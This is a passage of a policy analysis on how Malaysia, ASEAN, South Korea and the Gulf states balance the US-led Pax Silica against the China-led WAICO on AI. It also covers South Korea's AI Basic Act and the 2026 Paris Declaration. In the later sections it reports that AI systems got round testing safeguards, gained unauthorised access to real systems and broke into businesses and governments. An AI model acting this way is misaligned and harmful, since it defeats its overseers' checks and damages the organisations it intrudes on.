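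Malaysia's formal links with China on AI go back at least to April 2025, when the two governments exchanged memoranda on the digital economy and on AI during a visit by Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Malaysia signs MoU with China to strengthen AI and digital economy* (2025).

Malaysia also belongs to a group that began with America's allies, the Friends Group of the Hiroshima AI Process, according to Twentytwo13's *Cooperation with other nations, international bodies allows Malaysia to be involved* (2025). The process is a voluntary framework that grew out of the G7's work on advanced AI. Belonging to both this group and WAICO connects Malaysia to two sets of possible rules, but it is a light hedge because neither requires much.

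Malaysian leaders describe all this as neutrality. On 18 November, Nizam (2026) reported in *Malaysia kekal ambil sikap berkecuali* that the prime minister had restated the country's non-aligned policy, arguing that every state may decide its own direction, whatever its size. The American chip rule was two days old, though the prime minister may not have had it in mind. A week later, *Pax Silica* (2026), a column in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, predicted that staying neutral would not be easy.

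Malaysia's specific reasons for joining WAICO are less well documented than Indonesia's or Brazil's. It most likely joined as insurance, because its industry depends on American technology and open markets, and membership is a small commitment. Training is a weaker explanation, since Malaysia can get it elsewhere. For instance, its cybersecurity agency held a workshop on AI with the UN's disarmament research institute from 24 to 26 November (Lopez Conte, 2026, *UNIDIR and Malaysia join forces on AI and cybersecurity*).

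### Why ASEAN has no position

Seven of ASEAN's 11 members have signed the WAICO agreement: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam. The Philippines and Singapore are in Pax Silica, and Thailand and Timor-Leste have joined neither. ASEAN decides by consensus, so the Philippines, a treaty ally of the United States, and Laos, a founder of the Chinese-led body, would both have to agree to any common position. Taking no common position is much easier and leaves each member free to choose its own.

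Phar Kim Beng, a Malaysian specialist in geopolitics, thinks silence will not be enough to keep ASEAN neutral. The Star's *Vital for Asean to invest in STEM education, AI development* (2026) reports his argument that it can stay neutral only if it becomes technologically independent. He is right that dependence makes neutrality fragile, as the chip rule showed, but no ASEAN country is close to making its own frontier models or the most advanced chips. For the next few years, having a choice of suppliers is a more realistic aim than independence.

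ASEAN has done more on AI rules than on the rivalry. Singapore led the drafting of the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which ministers launched in February 2024. It advises governments and companies on using conventional AI responsibly. A second guide, released in January 2025, covers six risks of generative AI and also discusses the "frontier and systemic risks" of highly advanced models, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*. Both guides are voluntary, and developers face no penalty for ignoring them.

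The working group that wrote the second guide dates from March 2024, and Singapore chairs it. It shares information, runs workshops and drafts regional standards, and had met five times by September 2025. Its outside partners include the United States, China, the European Union, Microsoft and Google. ASEAN can so work with both the United States and China on technical matters without deciding which of their organisations its members should join.

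The newest part is the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which Malaysia has championed. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*, an official Malaysian account, describes plans to help members at different stages build safe AI, with training, joint research and a permanent secretariat in Malaysia. The network's public record so far consists mostly of such plans. It is not known to have run a joint test of a model, whereas Singapore has already led one in the region.

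If the plans go ahead, a member of Pax Silica will chair ASEAN's working group on AI, and a founder of WAICO will host ASEAN's safety network. The two countries would have to cooperate on testing, regardless of relations between the US and China.

### How much the region can do about safety

Money and skills limit these efforts at least as much as diplomacy does. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) draws on six roundtables that the non-profit AI Safety Asia held between September 2024 and March 2025. It found that every government in the region recognised the importance of AI, but that many countries had poor data, weak cybersecurity and a shortage of capacity, including for managing AI risks.

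Chua and colleagues call the region's diversity a "double-edged sword" because it gives ASEAN experience with many languages and legal systems but makes it hard to agree on a single set of rules. They recommend compatible approaches instead of identical laws, and closer cooperation on catastrophic risk. Their evidence comes from discussions with officials and experts, so it is more informative about what governments see as obstacles than about whether any institute can test a frontier model.

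ASEAN had still not endorsed a regional roadmap for responsible AI, released in March 2025, when Chua and colleagues published in August. Indonesia was still finalising a national AI roadmap and ethical guidelines when it signed the WAICO agreement. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are not known to have funded bodies that test frontier models before release.

### Alignment, insurance or voice

The table compares the three countries.

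| | Brazil | Indonesia | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | No known talks | In talks, not a member | No known talks |
| Main American ties | Cloud services; declaration with California | Trade agreement of February 2026 | Data centres, chips and trade |
| Main Chinese ties | Supercomputing and language models | WAICO; wider cooperation on AI | Memoranda on AI and the digital economy |
| Safety at home | Bill passed by the Senate | Ethical guidelines in preparation | Planned host of ASEAN's safety network |
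| Likeliest motive for joining WAICO | Insurance against the United States, and voice | Insurance, with voice and training | Insurance |

None of the three has clearly aligned with China, though Brazil comes closest on supply. This judgement is most certain for Indonesia, whose minister publicly defended both initiatives, and least certain for Malaysia, whose reasons must be inferred from its trade and other memberships.

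Better evidence of whether these countries are hedging or aligned with China could arrive soon. A hedging country would probably ratify slowly and keep talking to Washington, and would look for a way to satisfy both powers if the State Department sent its letter about rival initiatives. An aligned country would ratify early and give up on Pax Silica. It would also keep choosing Chinese suppliers when American ones offered better terms, which would be the strongest evidence of alignment because the choice would cost it money.

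A government that joined WAICO to have a voice would propose texts, seek posts in the secretariat and sometimes vote against China, while one that joined for training would send staff to courses and take little interest in the drafting. If WAICO ever wrote a standard for evaluating models, that would be a further test, because Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia would have to decide whether to adopt it, follow the guidance of the testing network to which Kenya belongs, or accept results from both.

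## South Korea and the Gulf states: security partners of the United States

South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar and Saudi Arabia are missing from the published lists of WAICO's founders. They rely on American protection and chips but also do a lot of business with China. Their safety records differ more than their diplomacy does. South Korea has a binding law that covers the largest AI models and an institute to study their risks, whereas the three Gulf states have mostly signed declarations.

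### Whether they hedge at all

South Korea is not a hedger under Lim and Cooper's definition, which requires ambiguity about shared security interests. It has been a treaty ally of the United States for more than seventy years, and its trade with China does not make that alliance less clear. On AI, Draudt-Véjares and Lee (2026) similarly argue in *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* that South Korea chose in the 2020s to align heavily with the United States on technology as well as security, and that its strategy is not ambiguous.

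South Korea expects something in return. Samsung and SK Hynix make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that Nvidia's AI processors need, and American companies would struggle to replace them quickly. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive promised to supply South Korea with 260,000 of its latest processors by 2030. That month South Korea and the United States also signed a Technology Prosperity Deal, under which they will cooperate on AI standards as well as on hardware and models.

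Tran instead treats South Korea as a case of "delay and hedging", in which a government puts off commitments because it cannot tell which technologies and rules will win. That fits the recent record poorly, since South Korea signed both the Pax Silica Declaration and the San Francisco Declaration on the day they opened. On supply, "alignment" describes its position better. Draudt-Véjares and Lee warn that alignment could leave South Korea trapped inside American systems, or without a reliable partner if the United States pulled back from the region.

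The Gulf states are harder to classify than South Korea because none has as firm a defence treaty. President Trump promised to defend Qatar in a 2025 executive order, but a later president could revoke the order. These looser ties make it less certain whom the Gulf states would support in a crisis between the United States and China. The UAE and Qatar have since reduced that uncertainty, at least over technology. Qatar became the eighth country to sign the Pax Silica Declaration on 12 January 2026, according to Perez of the technology news site MeriTalk, and both countries signed the San Francisco Declaration in November.

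Saudi Arabia has joined neither Pax Silica nor, as far as the published lists show, WAICO. The Washington Institute's *Saudi AI Ambitions Create a U.S. Opening* describes the kingdom as wanting both more technological autonomy and more American business deals. That could be hedging, but a state that joins neither side's initiative is closer to non-alignment unless it also pursues offsetting policies.

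The looser test applied to the other countries is less conclusive here. South Korea, the UAE and Qatar have each joined the American coalition without publicly refusing a place in the Chinese-led organisation, so all three could be hedging if they kept a real fallback. Lim and Cooper's test is more useful because it depends on whether anyone doubts where these states stand, and there is very little doubt about South Korea.

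### South Korea's silence on WAICO

South Korea has made no known official statement about joining WAICO. It is not among the 37 members listed in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. Oman is the only Gulf monarchy on that list. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry now counts 38 founders, but the 38th is unidentified. It is very unlikely to be South Korea, the UAE or Qatar, which all signed the San Francisco Declaration a week after the ministry gave that figure.

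The United States and China both pressed Seoul in August 2026. 박 (2026), in *美, 한국 등 35개국에 "中 AI 진영과 양다리 안돼"*, relayed the Reuters report that the State Department's draft letter was meant for all 35 signatories of the June statement on AI opportunity, including South Korea. An American official said countries could not have it both ways. Less than a week later, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, visited Seoul and asked South Korea to avoid "taking sides" and to pursue genuine strategic autonomy.

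The South Korean replies were polite and committed the country to little. The national security adviser, Wi Sung-lac, said that South Korea wanted its relations with different countries to be "mutually compatible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese FM urges strategic cooperation, mutual trust in China-S. Korea ties* (2026). This was almost exactly Wang's phrase. The day before, the foreign minister, Cho Hyun, had said he hoped for closer cooperation with China on AI and faster talks on a wider free trade agreement, according to Xinhua's *Chinese FM calls for healthy, stable, sustainable China-S. Korea ties* (2026). Neither account mentions WAICO, although Xinhua, a Chinese state agency, would probably have reported any favourable comments about it.

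South Korea's position on WAICO therefore counts as open. The founding agreement lets WAICO's council grant observer status to any non-member state, so South Korea could go further without joining, though that would still be awkward to explain to the US government.

Seoul has put its effort into other bodies, some of which include both the United States and China. Its ambassador to the UN became a co-chair of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in October, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). Digital Today reported in May that South Korea also plans to host a Global AI Hub with nine international organisations, to write technical standards and help developing countries adopt AI. In June its standards agency signed a pact with its counterparts in Singapore, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, without the United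 States or China. Jhoo (2026), in *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules*, presents the pact as a bid for more influence amid the American–Chinese rivalry.

### What the AI Basic Act covers

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026 together with an enforcement decree that contains the detailed rules. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* lists the three areas that the Act regulates:

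- high-impact AI, which means systems in critical fields where mistakes could seriously affect people's safety or rights
- high-performance AI, which means the largest models
- generative AI, whose providers must tell people that they are using AI and label realistic synthetic content

The rules relevant to frontier safety are those on high-performance AI, which apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. Cooley (2026), a law firm, explains that this is a cumulative total. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a paper for the Stimson Center, describes it as a number of operations per second, which would be a very different rule. A supercomputer performing a billion billion operations per second would need more than three years to reach the cumulative total, so only the largest training runs qualify.

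The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US government's guide for American exporters, gives two criteria that apply in addition to computing: the system uses state-of-the-art technology, and it could have a broad impact on fundamental rights. The second is open to argument, because a model might be dangerous if an attacker could learn from it how to make a pathogen, yet have no broad effect on anyone's rights in ordinary use.

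An operator whose system qualifies must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life. It must also maintain a risk management plan, protect users and report to the government on these measures. These duties resemble those companies accepted voluntarily at Seoul in 2024, except that a ministry can enforce them. But the Act doesn't set a level of danger at which an operator must withhold a model. Critics cited by Lee complain that the assessments and paperwork concern processes and do little to ensure that the system is safe.

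The Act also applies to foreign companies. A company with no office in South Korea may have to appoint a local representative if its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won ($662 million), its AI revenue was at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or it has a million daily users in the country. The large American and Chinese developers would easily meet the total revenue threshold. In Kuik's terms, South Korea has taken a position on frontier models without siding with either the United States or China, since the same duties apply whichever country a developer comes from.

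A threshold based on computing power could still affect American and Chinese companies differently. American laboratories generally have more computing power than their Chinese rivals, so a capable Chinese model might stay below the threshold while an American model of similar ability crossed it. This would be a side effect of an imperfect measure, and nothing suggests that South Korean legislators intended it.

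### Small fines and a year of grace

The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. For a foreign company that just meets the revenue threshold for needing a representative, that is 0.003% of annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million. Lee argues that the Korean maximum would be negligible for most medium-sized or large companies and should be raised.

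The ministry has a stronger power than the fine. Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* explains that officials first order a company to correct a problem, and fine it only if it persistently fails to comply. The American guide also mentions suspension orders. A company could ignore a $20,000 fine, but it would find it much harder to ignore an order to suspend its service in a rich country with millions of paying users. It is unclear whether the ministry would ever use that power against a leading American model, given how much South Korea depends on the United States.

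For now, the ministry is hardly enforcing the Act. It has promised a grace period of at least a year, which officials may extend. During this period, it will generally not fine companies or open fact-finding investigations, except after serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. The Act's duties are in force because the ministry rejected calls to suspend them, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

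Companies had asked for much more. One lawmaker proposed delaying the Act until January 2029, and in a December 2025 survey of 101 local AI start-ups, 98% said they were not ready to comply. Legislators defended the Act by pointing out that 80 to 90% of it promotes the industry. South Korea has the highest grade of commitment, binding law, but the part on frontier models is a fairly small piece of an industrial policy, and officials have yet to show that they will enforce it.

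The United States has not visibly punished South Korea for passing the Act. The International Trade Administration calls the Act more flexible than the EU's, says the country remains attractive and advises American companies to prepare. Washington might have reacted differently to heavy fines. Still, a close security partner has imposed legal duties on American frontier developers and remained in the inner group of Pax Silica.

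### The institute and its access to models

South Korea set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, a month before the Assembly passed the Act. In June 2026 the institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI. The two will prepare a framework for evaluating AI security and exchange technical information, so that safety tests reflect Korean language and society. South Korea was the fourth country to form such a partnership with OpenAI, according to Bernama's *S. KOREA BECOMES 4TH COUNTRY TO FORGE AI SECURITY ALLIANCE WITH OPENAI* (2026).

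A few weeks earlier, the government had joined a separate OpenAI programme that gives public bodies access to the company's latest models for cyber defence. Digital Today reported that South Korea and Japan were the first Asian countries to join. The Korea Internet and Security Agency, not the institute, handles that work. Using a model to find security vulnerabilities in one's networks is different from testing whether the model is safe to release.

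These agreements are useful but voluntary, and OpenAI's published promises to the institute do not include letting it test models before release. The institute's budget is unclear. The institute has played a modest part in the international network's joint tests, so it looks like a useful junior partner to the British and Singaporean institutes.

### The terms of American chips in the Gulf

The United States has required licences for advanced chips bound for most of the Gulf since 2023, out of concern that China could obtain or use them there. This gave Washington a way to influence whom Gulf companies worked with. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the UAE's main AI company, in April 2024, after G42 agreed to phase out Chinese hardware. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's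 most advanced chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

On 10 July 2026 the United States loosened its export controls on the UAE for AI chips, military equipment and commercial satellites, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Freifeld links the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran. The UAE therefore earned better access partly through security cooperation unrelated to AI. Much less is public about the US export terms for Qatar.

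The arrangement also benefits South Korea, which has agreed to join Stargate, the American-backed data-centre project in Abu Dhabi. Associated Press of Pakistan reported that South Korea and the UAE would jointly develop AI and energy infrastructure there. The project needs American processors, which gives both countries a further reason to keep Washington's approval.

Like the San Francisco Declaration, these conditions concern who can obtain the technology, so they count as supply commitments and not as safety ones.

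### Chinese equipment and Chinese models

Chinese companies have been building in the Gulf for almost a decade. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have set up data centres, supplied telecoms networks and sold AI governance tools in Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain. China is especially well placed in smart-city projects such as Saudi Arabia's NEOM. Some Gulf companies have changed partners because of American chip sales, but the older Chinese systems still carry data.

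American officials regard Chinese systems in the Gulf as a risk to the chips installed near them. The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* argues that "significant loopholes" remain in the Gulf despite the new American rules that followed the Nvidia scandal of 2026. If Washington closes them, Gulf governments may have to replace working Chinese equipment at their own expense. Their willingness to do so would be good evidence that they are aligned with the United States.

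Chinese open-weight models are harder for Washington to control. A Gulf government can download one and run it on American chips without taking on any obligation to Beijing. This gives it a modest fallback if an American company withdraws a closed model, as Anthropic briefly did in June.

Draudt-Véjares and Lee report that South Korea's government eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, from its contest to build a national foundation model because Naver's entry used a component from Alibaba's Qwen to process images. The rules required competitors to design and train their models from scratch, so an American component would presumably have disqualified Naver too. The government wanted independence from both the United States and China, and Naver's elimination shows how difficult that is even for a strong technology company.

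### Safety policy in the Gulf

The Gulf states have said much less about severe risk. Saudi Arabia published a set of AI ethics principles in 2023, and the UAE published an AI charter in 2024. Both are guidance, and neither requires developers to test frontier models. The UAE signed all four summit declarations, Saudi Arabia signed three, and Qatar signed none. At the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, the UAE presented itself as a trusted partner committed to "responsible innovation", according to the state news agency's account, which Gulf News carried in *UAE, US deepen AI and technology partnership at Pax Silica Summit*.

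No testing body from any of the three Gulf states belongs to the international network or has taken a visible part in its work. There is no good evidence of a Gulf law on frontier models like South Korea's, or of a government institute that tests such models before release, though national efforts may exist that have attracted little notice abroad. On present evidence, the strongest safety commitment from any of the three is a signature, and the summit record does not include one from Qatar.

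Saudi Arabia joined the Global Partnership on AI, a forum linked to the OECD, in February 2026, as GPAI (2026) announced after a meeting in New Delhi. Members share research and policy tools and want more companies to report voluntarily on how they manage the risks of advanced AI. South Korea's science minister co-chaired the meeting with Singapore's Josephine Teo.

### What the four companies did after Seoul

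South Korean and UAE companies differ much less in their safety commitments than their governments do. Under the Seoul pledge, Naver and Samsung in South Korea and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in the UAE each had to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit.

Naver published its framework a month later, in June 2024. It covers the risks of people losing control of an AI system or misusing it. The company said it would assess its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their abilities suddenly grew sixfold. G42 followed in February 2025 with a framework that focuses on biological weapons and cyberattacks and ties stronger safeguards to capability thresholds.

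Of the two companies' lists of dangers, G42's is closer to what the ministers at Seoul described. Both companies wrote their own rules, though, and neither framework shows that the company has ever delayed a model because of a test result. The records of Samsung and TII are less clear and do not establish whether either company has kept its promise.

### Why the records differ

The table compares the four countries.

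| | South Korea | UAE | Qatar | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American protection | Defence treaty | Partnership, no comparable treaty | Executive order of 2025 | Partnership, no comparable treaty |
| Pax Silica | Founder | Signed | Signed | Not signed |
| WAICO | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Main Chinese links | Trade and supply chains | Telecoms, data centres | Telecoms, data centres | Telecoms, data centres, smart cities |
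| Companies in the Seoul pledge | Naver, Samsung | G42, TII | None | None |
| Highest safety commitment | Binding law, lightly enforced | Signatures | None at the four summits | Signatures |

Industry explains part of the difference between the four countries. South Korea and the UAE had a place in the company pledge because they had AI developers, while Qatar and Saudi Arabia had no place in it. But industry does not explain why South Korea has its law and the UAE has no similar one, since the UAE also has ambitious developers and South Korean companies mostly wanted the law weakened or postponed. Dependence on the United States does not explain the difference either, because all four countries share it.

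Hosting a summit probably contributed to South Korea's decision to create a safety institute. CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges* reports that the country hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, then created the institute, and then passed the Act. Leaders at the summit had commended the creation of such institutes, so it would have been embarrassing for the host not to have one. There is less reason to think the summit led to the Act, because Korean legislators had been working on AI bills for several years before Seoul was chosen as the venue. India also hosted a summit, and it has a small institute but no AI law.

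Domestic politics explains the Act better. An abusive chatbot was shut down in 2021, a scandal over sexual deepfakes followed in 2024, and false AI-generated images circulated during the 2025 presidential election while officials were drafting the decree. Voters could demand a response from an elected assembly, and civil society groups and the national human rights commission pressed for stronger protection. These pressures also help explain why the Act covers labels and rights extensively and catastrophic risk relatively little.

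Gulf rulers face less organised pressure of this kind. They could issue a strict AI law faster than any parliament could pass one, but they are trying to attract developers and have little domestic reason to burden them. Four countries, three of them monarchies in the same region, are too few to separate the effect of political institutions from everything else the Gulf states share. Monarchy and reliance on American protection do not rule out a stronger stand, since Bahrain, which hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, signed the 2026 Paris Declaration.

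## The 2026 Paris Declaration: a safety text without either superpower

Bahrain was one of nine governments that signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security on 9 November 2026. Neither superpower signed, nor did any of the ten middle powers examined in the earlier sections. The declaration covers severe risk from frontier models, which the last two summit texts left out. AI developers also signed it.

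President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that about 50 people took part, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the president of Microsoft. Macron said afterwards that he had obtained commitments from everyone, though only 20 governments and organisations signed that day. On its own page, the Élysée calls the declaration the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

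### What the signatories promised

The declaration has three main commitments, and each mixes firm promises with wording that leaves the choice to the signatory.

| Commitment | Firm promises | Permissive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and risk management | Establish a common framework; publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format | Existing networks "can" help make results comparable; a shared repository "could" hold testing tools and results |
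| Responsibility of each actor | Comply with national safety standards; developers disclose known risks and build shutdown mechanisms | Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate"; governments "recognize the need" for clear liability law |
| Information sharing and early warning | Governments offer whistleblowers confidential channels | Signatories see value in stronger incident reporting and in exploring a mechanism for it |

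The evaluation framework is meant to deal with dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also covers risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". No summit declaration since the ministers' statement at Seoul in 2024 had been as direct about losing control of a model. But the signatories set no deadline for the framework and named no body to write it. They gave the international testing network a possible role in making results comparable. Each signatory decides which of its findings are too sensitive to publish.

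The strongest sentence in the declaration commits everyone to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised, and to independent evaluation. That commitment is only as demanding as the standards themselves. The EU's AI Act applies in Finland, France and the Netherlands, but Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are based in the United States, where testing for the government is voluntary. The text does not specify whose standards apply when a company sells in several countries.

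Developers promised, without the qualifier "where appropriate", to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The shutdown promise covers training and internal use, so it would apply even to unreleased models. It requires developers to be able to stop a model but lets them decide when to do so. It also doesn't cover copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. The developers acknowledge the risk that users will remove the safeguards from such models, but they promise no specific remedy.

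The declaration heavily qualifies its support for outside evaluation. Developers will support it where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and in line with existing practices, so a company that now chooses its own testers can keep doing so. The declaration does not explicitly require developers to test a model before release. It also omits the two most important parts of the Seoul company pledge, thresholds for intolerable risk and a promise to withhold a model that crossed them. Stanciuc points out that there are no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth.

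The passage on early warning is the weakest of the three. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential", but agree only that it would be valuable to strengthen existing arrangements and explore whether a new mechanism would help. They do not define a serious incident or set a time limit for reporting one. The promise to whistleblowers is much easier to check, because within a year or two it will be clear whether each of the nine governments has opened a confidential channel.

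The whole declaration ranks as a signature, the lowest grade of commitment on the scale used for the other countries. Several of its promises could lead to firmer commitments, but signatories would face no penalty for ignoring them.

### Who signed, and who did not

Counts differ because the list changed overnight. The launch-day version, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), names six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations. Press reports used those figures. By the next morning the list from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs had three more governments and one company fewer:

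- Governments at the launch: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- Governments added by 10 November: Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
- Companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs

The missing company is Sakana AI, a developer in Tokyo, and there is no public explanation for its absence. The wording also changed slightly, with verification among the urgent priorities in the Dutch and French versions but not in the Canadian one. The declaration remains open, so other governments may have joined since, but no later addition is known.

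The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. The American absence is the most informative because Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the discussion, so the administration presumably knew what was being proposed. China may not have been invited. Both governments' positions still count as open, since there is no deadline and neither is known to have publicly refused.

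Google and Meta are willing to sign some voluntary pledges. Both had signed the company pledge at Seoul and joined the White House accord in September, which Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026) describes as a moral agreement on self-control. In Paris, they would have signed alongside foreign governments and promised to follow standards set by national authorities. That might have deterred them, but neither company is known to have given a reason. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House accord and the Paris Declaration.

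### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The declaration cites an earlier text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), as part of its groundwork. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call at the UN General Assembly on 21 September 2026.

The leaders who signed it warned that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They made three requests:

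- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

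The leaders asked states only to "explore" an institution, and they did not say who would make testing mandatory. This is less than the demand for binding oversight that some press coverage suggested. Even so, the Call is stronger than the Paris Declaration on testing before release and on thresholds. The most likely reason is that only political leaders signed the Call, whereas the declaration needed wording that developers would also accept, but there is no public record of the negotiations to confirm this.

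Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the Call at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The 22 include both of Finland's leaders and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, put the number of countries at 21.

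Only five of the 20 countries that first supported the Call are listed as signatories of the Paris Declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The other 15, including Australia, Germany, Kenya, South Africa and Spain, are not listed, and neither is the Commission. Their absence does not mean that Germany or the Commission opposes testing frontier models. France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed the declaration but were not among the Call's first supporters.

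### Where the case countries stand

Kazakhstan, Singapore and the UAE signed the Call at its launch. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and South Korea did not, although the Call stayed open to them. None of these ten countries is on the list for the Paris Declaration.

France has not published a list of the governments it invited to sign the declaration, and none of the ten is known to have refused, so all ten positions remain open. There is at least some evidence that France was in contact with the UAE. On 10 November, the UAE joined dozens of countries in a separate French declaration on protecting children from unsafe AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). This shows that the UAE was willing to sign a French text on AI safety that week, but not that it had turned down the Paris Declaration.

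The Call is Kazakhstan's most specific position on frontier safety. It also fits the country's pattern of supporting everybody's proposals. Tokayev signed a request for mandatory testing in September, and 11 days later recommended a voluntary American accord as the basis for a UN treaty. Kazakhstan has no frontier developer, so neither proposal would impose much on its industry.

The request could affect the UAE directly, because G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute build large models there. The government could require them by law to test those models before release, but nothing suggests that it has. Singapore could do the same for models sold on its market. Until one of them passes such a law, the two governments' support for the Call is only a request that others act.

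### The Canadian and British positions

Canada has been unusually active on this subject for a country with no frontier model. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, brought together ministers from like-minded governments on 18 September, and Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the Call three days later. Canada was also among the first six governments to sign the Paris Declaration. It has never joined Pax Silica, but that does not prove it refused.

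Canada is pursuing both AI safety and a domestic supply of AI models. For safety policy, the government can draw on its own small safety institute and on researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, whose organisation LawZero supported the declaration. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026) links the new urgency about safety to AI agents that have tried, sometimes successfully, to break into businesses and governments. Canada also plans to invest up to $1.6 billion in the developer Cohere, which Scott calls a Canadian champion. Cohere could become a fallback if American models were unavailable, and public money may also make it more receptive to Canadian safety policy.

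Britain's decision to sign the 2026 declaration is easier to explain than its decision to sign in New Delhi. Britain had found the 2025 Paris statement too weak on security, and the 2026 declaration covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The declaration's promises on evaluation also suit a country with the best-funded institute in the network. It is unclear why Britain was not on the launch-day list.

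Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to make AI central to the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that London wanted to take international AI standards to the group. Agreement would be much harder to reach there, because the G20 includes both superpowers as well as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Korea, and it normally works by consensus. A standard adopted by the G20 would have far more weight than one agreed by nine governments, but its terms would probably be weaker.

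Britain and Canada had already renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes it as an extension of a May 2024 agreement on the science of AI safety. The two governments will work on compatible standards, share more information, and hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and testing methods. They will also "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, so they have not yet committed their institutes to testing a model together.

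Some of the sensitive information will pass through Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States. This choice of channel suggests that Britain and Canada are not trying to keep Washington at a distance.

### Hedging or coalition-building

Seven of the nine signatories are treaty allies of the United States: Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Bahrain hosts an American fleet, which leaves Sierra Leone as the only signatory without an obvious security tie to the United States. Five of the nine belong to Pax Silica. The allies cannot really hedge in Goh's sense, and the group also fails to meet Kuik's conditions because it has not matched the declaration with an offsetting commitment to China.

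The more plausible charge is that the signatories are hedging against Washington. When the G7 met in France in June, European governments were looking for limits on American power over AI, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Two of the signatories, Japan and France, had already linked AI risks to supply chains. On 1 April, their leaders agreed to cooperate more closely on the risks from AI models and to strengthen AI supply chains by working with a variety of partners and suppliers, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2026). At the same meeting, Macron supported Japan's wish to host an AI summit.

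France has continued to look for alternatives since the declaration. On 2 December it announced a public-private programme for research on European AI, in the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The programme is an attempt at a fallback that might reduce France's dependence on American companies, so it belongs under supply and is not a safety commitment.

The declaration looks more like an attempt to build a coalition. Its signatories want common methods and shared findings, which would be worth more if the United States joined, and they left the text open to others. They rely on three large American companies and on a testing network that includes the American institute. AI agents had also been breaking into real systems, which gave the signatories a reason to act unrelated to rivalry between states. Under Haacke and Ciorciari's distinction, that is a technological risk, and responding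 to it is not hedging.

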